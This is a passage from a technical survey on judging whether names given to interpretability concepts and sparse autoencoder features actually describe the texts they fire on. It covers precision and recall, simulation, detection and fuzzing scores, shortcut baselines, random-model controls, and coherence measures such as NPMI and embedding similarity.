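Ludan and colleagues compared their 2023 system's concept scores with human answers. Volunteers from a pool of 98 graduate students, who received extra course credit, answered the same concept questions as GPT-4 about restaurant reviews and news articles. The reference label was the majority answer, or "uncertain" if there was no clear majority.

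| Agreement between GPT-4 and people | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores, median concept | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Correlation of scores, average | 0.759 | 0.305 |
| Same answer, median concept | 0.893 | 0.549 |
| Same answer, average | 0.824 | 0.571 |

For restaurant reviews, the averages are lower than the medians, which suggests that a few concepts did much worse than the typical one. Anyone using such a vocabulary needs the figures for each concept.

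Correlation and the share of identical answers are sensitive to different errors. If GPT-4 had scored every review one step higher than people did, the correlation would have been perfect even though none of the answers matched. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" often both score 0, so confusing them lowers the share of identical answers without affecting the correlation. Neither measure separates false alarms from misses, so it would be useful to report precision and recall for each concept as well.

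The low figures for fake news come largely from concepts such as "Fact Checking", which nobody could judge from the article alone. The rule for split votes may have lowered the figures further, because when students disagreed, the label became "uncertain" and any definite answer from GPT-4 counted as wrong. Newer language models would probably do better on the restaurant questions, but they still couldn't judge a concept that depends on information missing from the article. Such a concept needs a new question or must be dropped before anyone measures its precision.

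### How much more often the property appears

Analysts often want to know how two collections differ, for example what one-star reviews mention more often than five-star reviews. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, define validity for this purpose. For a property h and collections A and B,

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

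T(h, x) is how certain three crowd workers are, on average, that h is true of text x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system looks for differences in one half of each collection, and the workers judge a random sample from the other half, so a description is not tested on the texts that suggested it. A one-sided t-test then checks whether V is above zero.

The formula can also test a concept name, with the firing texts as A and the silent texts as B. For "long wait", V is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. V is low for names that fit nearly every text. If "interesting aspects" fits 90% of the firing reviews and 90% of the silent ones, its precision is 0.90 but its V is 0.

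V can still be high when recall is low, because it compares rates and doesn't account for how many more silent texts there are. In the earlier table, "complaints about the service" has a V of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for "slow service", but its recall is only 0.35, compared with 0.90 for "slow service". A significant t-test is even weaker evidence. "Slow to bring the bill" has a V of only 0.12, but a few hundred labelled reviews would be enough to make that significant.

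*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier definition, in which the score is the share of random pairs, with one text from each collection, where people think the text from the first collection has more of the property. In principle, a majority of crowd workers judges each pair, but a language model replaced them when the system ranked its descriptions. Comparing pairs suits properties that come in degrees, such as how positive a text is. For a yes-or-no property, with ties counting as half, the pair score is (1 + V)/2, so a V of 0.85 corresponds to a pair score of 0.925.

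A valid description can still be useless. If A contains high-scoring essays and B low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition but, like a restatement of the label, gives no information about how the essays differ in style. In the 2023 study, evaluators therefore separately rate each description's relevance to the analyst's goal from 0 to 2.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, make a similar comparison between the responses of different language models. They use sparse autoencoder features to propose differences, then have a language model check every response for each proposed property. By this count, Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other frontier models. The check is sensible because counting how often a feature fires would be misleading if its name were inaccurate. The figure still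 depends on how well the language model recognizes the property.

### From the concept to its name

People often measure something about the texts a name fires on and report it as a fact about the named property. Suppose low ratings are 40 percentage points more common among reviews on which "long wait" fires than among the rest. The analyst may then write that mentioning a long wait makes a low rating 40 points more likely. But the system found only half of the roughly 925 reviews that mention a long wait.

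Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two differences can be apart:

|S(name) − S(concept)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(silent), P(property absent))

S(concept) is the size of the difference in average outcome between firing and silent texts, and S(name) is the size of the same difference between texts with and without the property. The outcome must lie between 0 and 1. For "long wait", the limit is 0.51/0.91, or about 0.56, so the 40-point difference between firing and silent reviews doesn't guarantee any difference between reviews that mention a long wait and those that don't. If precision and recall were both 0.90, the limit would be about 0.11, and S(name) would be between 29 and 51 points. The limit is a worst case, and the two differences may be much closer.

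HypotheSAEs tests its names before using them. GPT-4o proposes three names for each feature after reading ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly. GPT-4o-mini then decides which texts fit each name, out of 100 that activate the feature strongly and 100 that activate it weakly, and the tool keeps the name with the highest F1.

To test whether this choice matters, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features in restaurant reviews. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. One feature's best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", and its worst was about restaurants responding to problems or complaints. On 10,000 held-out reviews, which were not used to choose the names, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings and the worst explained 61%. This is good evidence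 that choosing by F1 produces more predictive names.

In ordinary use, the step helps less. Choosing the best of three names instead of generating just one raised F1 by 0.04, and choosing from five added another 0.01. Part of this gain may be luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. For congressional speeches, skipping the step gave 14 significant names instead of 15, with the same predictive accuracy.

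A high F1 on this test also doesn't establish high precision and recall in the collection. Every test text activates the feature, half of them strongly, while most texts in a real collection may not activate it at all. A name could therefore do well on the test and still fit hundreds of reviews on which the feature never fires.

### When the names match but the texts don't

Another check is whether a system finds the topics people have already assigned to a collection. Lam and colleagues did this with LLooM, their tool for finding and scoring concepts, on Wikipedia articles and US congressional bills. On average, its concepts covered 81% of the human topics for Wikipedia and 74% for the bills. GPT-3.5 matched the concepts with the topics, and its coverage figures differed from manual ones by 7 percentage points on average.

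These results show that LLooM finds many topics people consider important, but they don't show that it assigns the right articles to them. Movva and colleagues measured both for the names their tool produced from Wikipedia articles. The table below gives GPT-4o's judgment of how similar each name is in meaning to the human topic, and an F1 score comparing GPT-4o-mini's decisions about held-out articles with the human topic labels.

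| Human topic | Name from HypotheSAEs | Similarity of meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of The Simpsons | "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | "is about a New York State Route" | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Battles and conflicts since 1800 | "is about a historical battle" | 0.5 | 0.36 |

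The name for tropical storms got full marks for meaning, but it fits the labelled articles worse than the name for New York roads, which is plainly too narrow. An evaluator who compared only the names would miss this difference. Storms outside the Atlantic may account for some of the storm name's errors.

### The interpretability illusion

A name can fit one collection of texts and be wrong for another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how this can happen in BERT, a language model from 2018. A single neuron may appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. For example, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly might all be about slow service in a collection of restaurant reviews, and about late trains in a collection of news articles. Someone who had seen only the reviews could confidently give the neuron a name that doesn't fit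 the news articles.

The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal space and the narrowness of common text collections. BERT represents each sentence as a point in that space, and the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are the points furthest in one direction. A collection fills only part of the space, so its furthest points may lie close together and have similar meanings. The furthest points in another collection may lie elsewhere and share a different meaning.

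The same illusion arises for weighted combinations of neurons, so analysing several neurons together doesn't avoid it. A coherent list of top texts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or a combination stands for one concept, even if people can easily spot an intruder in the list. Reading texts that produce weaker firings helps, but a pattern missing from the collection won't appear in any sample.

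Unlike BERT's neurons, which had no special training to make them interpretable, sparse autoencoder features are meant to have a single meaning each. Their names still don't reliably fit new data. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that ready-made feature descriptions are usually poor for data unlike the autoencoder's training data. Jiang and colleagues started with 61,521 existing descriptions, but relabelled the 200 features that differed most between models before summarising the differences.

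### Reusing a name on new data

In restaurant reviews, nearly every mention of half an hour is about waiting, so a system that responds to any length of time would seem to detect waits. Suppose a hotel chain applies the "long wait" concept to its guests' reviews. Hotel guests also write that the airport is half an hour away, and the concept fires on those reviews too, so its name no longer describes all the reviews it fires on.

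Precision can fall when a concept is rarer, even if the system's error rates stay the same. In the restaurant reviews, the system fired on 49% of the 925 reviews with a long wait and on 0.55% of the rest, for a precision of 0.90. If only 100 of 10,000 hotel reviews mention a long wait, the same rates produce about 49 correct firings and 55 false alarms, and precision drops to 0.47.

Reusing a name requires testing it again on every new collection. Carlson goes further, writing new descriptions from the researcher's own data and scoring them on texts held out from that data. A shorter check may be enough for a concept that people have already tested elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know the old name reads firing texts from the new collection and suggests a name. If the suggestion is close to the old one, annotators label 50 random firing texts. If 45 fit the old name, precision is probably between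 0.79 and 0.96. If only 20 fit, it is probably between 0.28 and 0.54, and the name or the system has to change. Measuring recall requires a new sample of silent texts, those the system didn't fire on, because any texts it missed are among them.

If a concept needs different names in two collections, an analyst can use each name where it fits. But a chart comparing how often the concept fires in each would be misleading, because it would compare mentions of waits for food in one collection with mentions of distance to the airport in the other.

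Each concept record should list the collection used to measure precision and recall, the number of texts labelled and the version of the system. Replacing the language model that answers the concept question also requires a new test, even on the same reviews, because the new model may use a different cutoff for what counts as a long wait.

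## Scoring a name by how well it predicts where the concept fires

Annotators can label 300 reviews for one concept, but labelling that many for every feature is impractical when a sparse autoencoder can have millions. An explanation-based score replaces the annotators with a language model judge, which reads only a feature's name or description and predicts where the feature fires. The evaluator then compares these predictions with the actual firings.

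The score is useful when someone has named an existing feature. It is nearly circular for a Text Bottleneck Model, where a language model uses the concept question to decide whether the concept fires. A second model given the same question will mostly agree with the first, even on reviews that both misclassify.

### Simulation

The procedure dates from 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activity on each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short description. In the next step, called simulation, it had only the description and predicted the neuron's activity on every token of ten texts. Five were texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and five were random. The score is the correlation between the real activity a and the predicted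 activity s, over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose the description is "waiting" and there are two short texts:

| | We | waited | an | hour | The | soup | was | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 36/√(54 × 56) = 0.65. Predicting 4 instead of 8 for "waited" wouldn't change it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A cruder simulator that predicted 3 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second would still score 0.58, even though it would predict the same value for "waited" and "an".

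OpenAI published descriptions for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,700 of them scored 0.8 or more.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced tests that need less compute and have yes-or-no answers in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that yes-or-no answers lose little information for sparse autoencoder features, because these features are inactive on nearly every text and so most of the variation is between firing and not firing.

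In detection, the judge reads a whole text and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the text's tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether all the marked tokens fit the feature's description. One example in Paulo and colleagues' prompts describes a feature for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In detection, the right answer is yes for a text about the Patriots' tight end and no for one about months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the right answer is yes if "tight end" is marked, but no if "defensive" and "to the" are marked.

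A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of firing examples that got a yes and the share of non-firing examples that got a no.

At 2024 prices, scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation cost $3,600 when the judge predicted all tokens at once and $18,700 when it predicted them one by one.

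Paulo and colleagues tested over 500 features, each on 100 texts where it fired and 100 where it didn't. They took ten of the firing texts from each tenth of the range of firing strengths. The median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Fuzzing scores also agreed moderately well with human ratings.

The same description can score very differently on different tests. One feature, described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the judge could see that it fit. Without marks, the description helped little because linking verbs can appear in almost any text. Another feature fired on parts of web addresses and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which parts of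 it would activate the feature. Over 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44, so papers that report "the interpretability score" should name the test.

### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made detection part of a standard benchmark. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini reads a description and judges whether each of 14 texts activates the feature. Two are the texts that activate it most strongly, two are other activating texts chosen with a preference for stronger activation, and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks.

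Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, and a difference between two single runs was unlikely to be noise only if it was at least 0.016. The score is steady enough to compare very different autoencoders. But when Chanin trained four similar versions three times each, the differences between their scores couldn't be reliably distinguished from random variation in training. Karvonen and colleagues also note that such scores often fail to distinguish between designs.

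The score of any one name is far less certain than these averages, which cover 1,000 features. Each name is scored on 14 texts, so one changed answer moves its score by 0.07.

### Texts that fit the name but don't trigger the feature

In the previous section's example, annotators found a long wait in 90% of the reviews on which "long wait" fired and in 5% of those on which it was silent. A judge that read every review correctly would have a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925 on detection, even though the concept missed about half of all the reviews that describe a long wait. The score is high because balanced accuracy weights the firing and silent groups equally, although there are far more silent reviews.

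The problem is worse for rare properties, because a small random sample will seldom contain a text where the description predicts wrongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test would expose the error only if at least one of the five random texts contained "2001". If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. When p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get full marks.

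The study avoided this by having GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each description. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, described as colour words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Across 300 neurons, the correlation between a description's F1 and its OpenAI score was −0.1. All 300 had OpenAI scores of at least 0.8, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to see. Still, among these high-scoring descriptions, the score did not help identify the accurate ones.

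Some descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. A judge has to choose an interpretation, so the score depends partly on that choice.

A good description will still predict poorly if the feature fires erratically. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked it for ten new, similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

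Most of the 2,061 features tested in one large autoencoder did well, but a high interpretability score did not guarantee that a feature would fire on the new texts. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the SAEBench test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24.

The generated texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with real examples without knowing which were which. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, people judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real texts. The failures therefore came mostly from the features. However, the study left out rare features and those that didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded most of the autoencoder's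 features and may have favoured simple ones.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a "maths" feature may stop firing on algebra once a separate "algebra" feature exists. Similarly, a "slow service" feature might fire on every kind of delay except a late bill, because another feature covers late bills. People who read only the texts it fires on would find nothing wrong with the name. Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, perhaps partly because they have a larger number of narrow features to take over such cases.

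To test the name instead of the feature, an evaluator can have the model write texts from the name alone. If few of them trigger the feature, either the name is too broad or the feature is insensitive. Tian and colleagues' method helps to tell which, because it measures the feature without using the name.

### High scores without the claimed role

A description may predict when a neuron fires even if the neuron has no effect on the model's answers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested for such an effect by copying neuron activity from one text to another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test replaced the activity of selected neurons on this text with their activity on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

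Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, though descriptions of numerical expressions did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the model had suitable neurons, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a weak relationship between sparse autoencoders' interpretability scores and how well their features steer a language model. Steering means strengthening a feature while the model writes, so strengthening a "cake" feature should make the model write about cake. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and scored each one's interpretability with SAEBench. Kendall's rank correlation between this score and steering was 0.30, which means the autoencoder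 with the better score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. When they kept only the features with the strongest influence on the next word, the correlation was about zero.

A feature with a clear role can also get a low score. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model write words about reputation. It fires before those words, in contexts that are hard to summarise, and its detection score was only 0.6.

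### Scores that a rule can earn without the description

A judge's score of 84% is evidence that the descriptions are good only if a simple rule that never sees them can't score as well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such rules in four public scoring systems.

The largest test used Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, descriptions and scores. Chen took 500 random features of the small GPT-2 model and their 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. A typical run had 20 firing excerpts and five silent ones. In a firing excerpt, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's peak activity. In a silent excerpt, it marks as many tokens as are active at any level in the average firing excerpt, rounded up. More tokens are active than reach 30% of the peak, so silent excerpts had more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in firing excerpts.

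Chen's rule counts the marks in an excerpt and answers no when the count matches that of the silent excerpts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same runs. For one feature, every firing excerpt had one mark and every silent excerpt had two, so the rule got all 25 right.

The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks the silent excerpts carried. A second rule, which doesn't use this information, gives a yes if an excerpt has fewer marks than the largest count in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen devised it after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the judges scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of Gemma 2 features, it wasn't clearly better than the judges.

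Other rules exploit the way the software cuts and arranges the texts.

| Test items | Language model with the description | Rule without the description |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 1,001 GPT-2 runs (balanced accuracy) | 0.838 | 0.969: count the marks |
| Fuzzing, 27 Gemma 2 runs (balanced accuracy) | 0.794 | 0.981: count the marks |
| OpenAI's simulation texts, 400 neurons (correlation) | 0.160 | 0.227: predict activity throughout the first five texts |
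| New excerpts cut at random points, 49 features (correlation) | 0.331 | 0.003: predict activity on the middle token |

The third rule works because OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first. GPT-4 was not given that order, so it couldn't have used it. The result is like that of the crude simulator in the "waiting" example, which scored 0.58 just by picking out the text about waiting.

In the last row, Chen removed the position cue. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the firing ones peak on the ninth token. Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it had the right description, and 0.013 when it had another feature's. The open model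 Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Descriptions therefore contain information that a judge can use even without the position cue.

The existence of these shortcuts doesn't prove that the original judges used them. When Chen gave silent excerpts the same pattern of marks as firing ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, fell by only 0.001. The other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position of the marks. It accepted firing excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those excerpts may also have been harder.

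The study casts doubt on the level of the scores but doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones. A follow-up experiment found that the drop came from the new excerpts being longer, not from the position of the peak. Features that scored well on one set still tended to score well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen also rescored a published comparison between two autoencoders without the mark cues, and the difference between their scores barely changed.

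That is weak evidence that rankings in general are undistorted, because the test for distorted rankings might have missed a real distortion. When Chen planted a position cue in half of 43 features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

### Random features and untrained models

Even a judge that relies entirely on the description can give high scores to features of little interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose internal weights were random, so the models had learned nothing about language. In many settings, including the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), features from the random model got fuzzing scores close to those from the trained model. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced every occurrence of a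 word with new random noise.

An untrained network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "soup" and little else. "The word soup" is then a correct description, and its high score is justified. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the fuzzing score doesn't measure: features from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while features from the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular words.

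Paulo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their random baseline scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. But they left the autoencoder untrained, whereas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained language models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's internal activity. Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines:

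- The decoder keeps its random starting directions, and the encoder learns.
- The decoder learns, but each direction has to stay close to its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
- The encoder keeps its random weights, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

These baselines scored up to 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced the data fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

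These results matter most to researchers who want to know what a model has learned. An analyst who only needs to know whether a name describes the texts a feature fires on can still use a random feature with an accurate name. But the analyst can't cite the score as evidence that the feature is important to the model. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

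### Controls to run with every score

The easiest control is to shuffle the names and have the judge score each feature again with another feature's name. The score should fall to about chance. If it stays high, either the judge is using something other than the name or the names are so vague that they fit each other's texts. When all the concepts are complaints, even a precise name such as "cold food" may partly predict where "slow service" fires, so the evaluator should look at the pairs that score highest.

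The next control is a set of rules that never use the name. These can use the number and position of the marks for fuzzing, predict activity at a fixed position for simulation, or use length or star rating for whole reviews. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best such rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled description does not beat that rule. Simulation also requires measuring how much of the correlation comes from differences between tokens within the same text. For Jev on the new excerpts, this was 0.285 of the 0.331, so most of its score came from picking out the right words.

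Matched negatives remove the shortcuts at their source. Silent examples should have the same length as firing ones, the same number of marks and the same spread of positions. Chen gives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule can reach from the marks alone:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

D is the largest difference between firing and silent examples in how often their marks have any given property. Suppose 90% of firing examples and 10% of silent ones have exactly one mark, and the rest have two. Then D is 0.80, and a rule that only counts marks can score 0.90. If the marks are distributed the same way in both groups, D is 0 and no rule based only on the marks can beat 0.50.

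Matching the marks doesn't make the texts themselves hard to tell apart. Paulo and colleagues point out that random silent texts rarely contain the word a feature fires on, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest taking silent texts from features with similar directions. For "long wait", near misses might include reviews about waiting for a table, rushed meals and cold food. In this invented example, each score comes from 50 firing and 50 silent reviews:

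| Balanced accuracy | Random silent reviews | Near-miss silent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the name "long wait" | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Judge with another concept's name | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rule: yes to every one- or two-star review | 0.80 | 0.52 |

With random reviews, most of the judge's above-chance accuracy could come from recognising unhappy customers. Using near misses rules that out, but the judge marks 30 of the 50 silent reviews as matches. Someone has to read those 30 to find out whether the name is too broad or the feature fails to fire on reviews that fit the name.

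## Automatic measures from word statistics, embeddings and accuracy

A language model judge has to read a description and a batch of texts for every concept it scores. Other measures need only word counts, vectors or the model's accuracy, so an evaluator can compute them for thousands of concepts in minutes. Each is a proxy for something that people would otherwise have to judge.

| Measure | What it computes | What it stands in for |
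|---|---|---|
| Word coherence | How often a concept's main words occur near each other | Whether people recognise one theme |
| Embedding coherence | How similar the vectors of its strongest-firing words are | Whether people understand the concept |
| ConceptSim | How similar the texts it fires on are | Whether the concept has a single meaning |
| Label accuracy | How often the model predicts the task label correctly | Whether the concepts are good |
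| Clarity | A combination of accuracy, concept precision and the number of active concepts | Whether people can rely on the explanation |

Swapping the concepts' names would not change the first four scores if each concept still fired on the same texts. At best, these four scores show whether a concept has a theme that someone could name. Clarity does compare each name with the texts its concept fires on, but it needs reference labels.

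### Word coherence

Word coherence starts from a concept's main words, such as the ten most probable words of a topic, and counts how often they occur together in a large collection called the reference corpus. The usual formula is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))) / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. NPMI is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never occur together. A topic's score is the average NPMI of all pairs of its main words, so a topic with ten main words has 45 pairs.

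Suppose "waiter" occurs in 200 of 10,000 stretches of text, "slow" in 100, and both in 20. If the words occurred independently, we would expect both in only 2, so NPMI is log(0.002/0.0002) / −log(0.002) = 2.30/6.21 = 0.37. If "waiter" and "waitress" each occur in 200 stretches and occur together in 4, the number expected by chance, their NPMI is 0 despite their similar meanings. Two rare words that occur in the same three stretches and nowhere else have the maximum NPMI of 1, even if most readers don't know either of them.

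Researchers had good reasons to adopt NPMI. Chang and colleagues had found that statistical fit was a poor guide to what people recognise, and Lau and colleagues showed in 2014 that NPMI correlated with human judgments of topics. According to *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), NPMI then became the most common way to argue that a new topic model was better than earlier ones. But the 2014 evidence came from classical topic models, and researchers went on to use NPMI for neural ones, which produce rather different topics.

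*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None of the papers had people evaluate coherence. About three quarters didn't state which reference corpus they had used, although automatic coherence scores depend on it.

The researchers then compared one classical and two neural models on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics per model. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic by finding an intruder or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale. One neural model had clearly the highest NPMI, but the human results differed much less between models. Workers found 70% to 80% of the intruders for every model, and average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8. They found more intruders for the neural model but rated the classical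 model's topics higher.

NPMI was also a weak guide to individual topics. Its Spearman correlation with human scores was between 0.17 and 0.43 for intruders and between 0.28 and 0.48 for ratings, depending on the corpora. By comparison, one person's scores correlated at 0.75 on average with the mean of the other people's scores. These are some of the topics on which NPMI and people differed most:

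| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6mo", "earns", "otc", "qtr", "nyse" | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker", "weeks" | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| "medicaid", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| "city", "mayor", "officials", "governor" | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. These abbreviations often appear together but mean little to most people. Topics with higher automatic scores tended to have less familiar words (a correlation of −0.29). Workers knew the words in the winning neural model's topics about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. The second topic comes from property listings, which are a real category in the newspaper, so people's low scores for it may be misleading.

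To see how often NPMI would mislead someone choosing between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores. The best alternative measure was still wrong about a fifth of the time. When NPMI did not differ significantly, the human scores did in about half to three quarters of cases.

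Hoyle's later PROXANN study compares word coherence with language model judges. NPMI is also a problem for concept names because many good concepts have no typical vocabulary. Reviewers can describe a long wait in hundreds of ways, and few words are specific to a concept like "complains politely".

### Embedding coherence

Embedding models can recognise that "waiter" and "waitress" are related even if the two words rarely occur together. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, used this to estimate how readable a concept is, meaning how easily people can understand it. Their method has three steps:

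1. Run about 2,500 short passages through the language model and find the words on which the concept fires most strongly.
2. Remove the surrounding words one at a time to find those that affect the firing most, and keep the ten words that matter most overall.
3. Turn each word into a vector and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.

If the words include "late", "delayed" and "queue", the three pairs might have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for an average of 0.70. Replacing "queue" with "parsley" could lower the last two to 0.1 each and the average to 0.33.

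A second version scores the words the model becomes most likely to write when the concept is strongly active. The two versions can give very different results for the same concept, because the kind of word that activates a concept may differ from the kind it makes the model more likely to write.

Li and colleagues tested the measure on 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from a small language model. Three people from the researchers' institution rated both sets of words for each concept from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced the concept. The table gives Kendall's rank correlations.

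| Compared with human ratings | Words that trigger the concept | Words the concept encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the triggering words | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Cosine similarity of the encouraged words | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Distance between the triggering words | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Distance between the encouraged words | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Simulation score from GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Another human rater | 0.77 | 0.75 |

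Cosine similarity matches human judgment fairly well, though not as closely as a second person does. For triggering words, replacing cosine similarity with the distance between the same vectors lowers the correlation from 0.56 to 0.19, so the usefulness of an "embedding similarity" measure can depend heavily on its formula.

The paper recommends cosine similarity as an inexpensive substitute for people in large evaluations and describes it as better than the GPT-4 score. On triggering words, however, the two are practically tied, as the GPT-4 score has a slightly lower Kendall correlation and a slightly higher Pearson correlation (0.70 against 0.68). Cosine similarity has a clearer advantage in price, since the GPT-4 score cost about $1 per concept at the time.

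The correlation of 0.56 may also overstate how good cosine similarity is. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than neurons with both people and the automatic measures, so part of the correlation could come from the difference between the two groups. A measure could separate the groups and still be poor at distinguishing good features from bad ones.

### Testing the measures themselves

Li and colleagues also used methods from psychological testing to check whether each measure gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what it is supposed to (validity).

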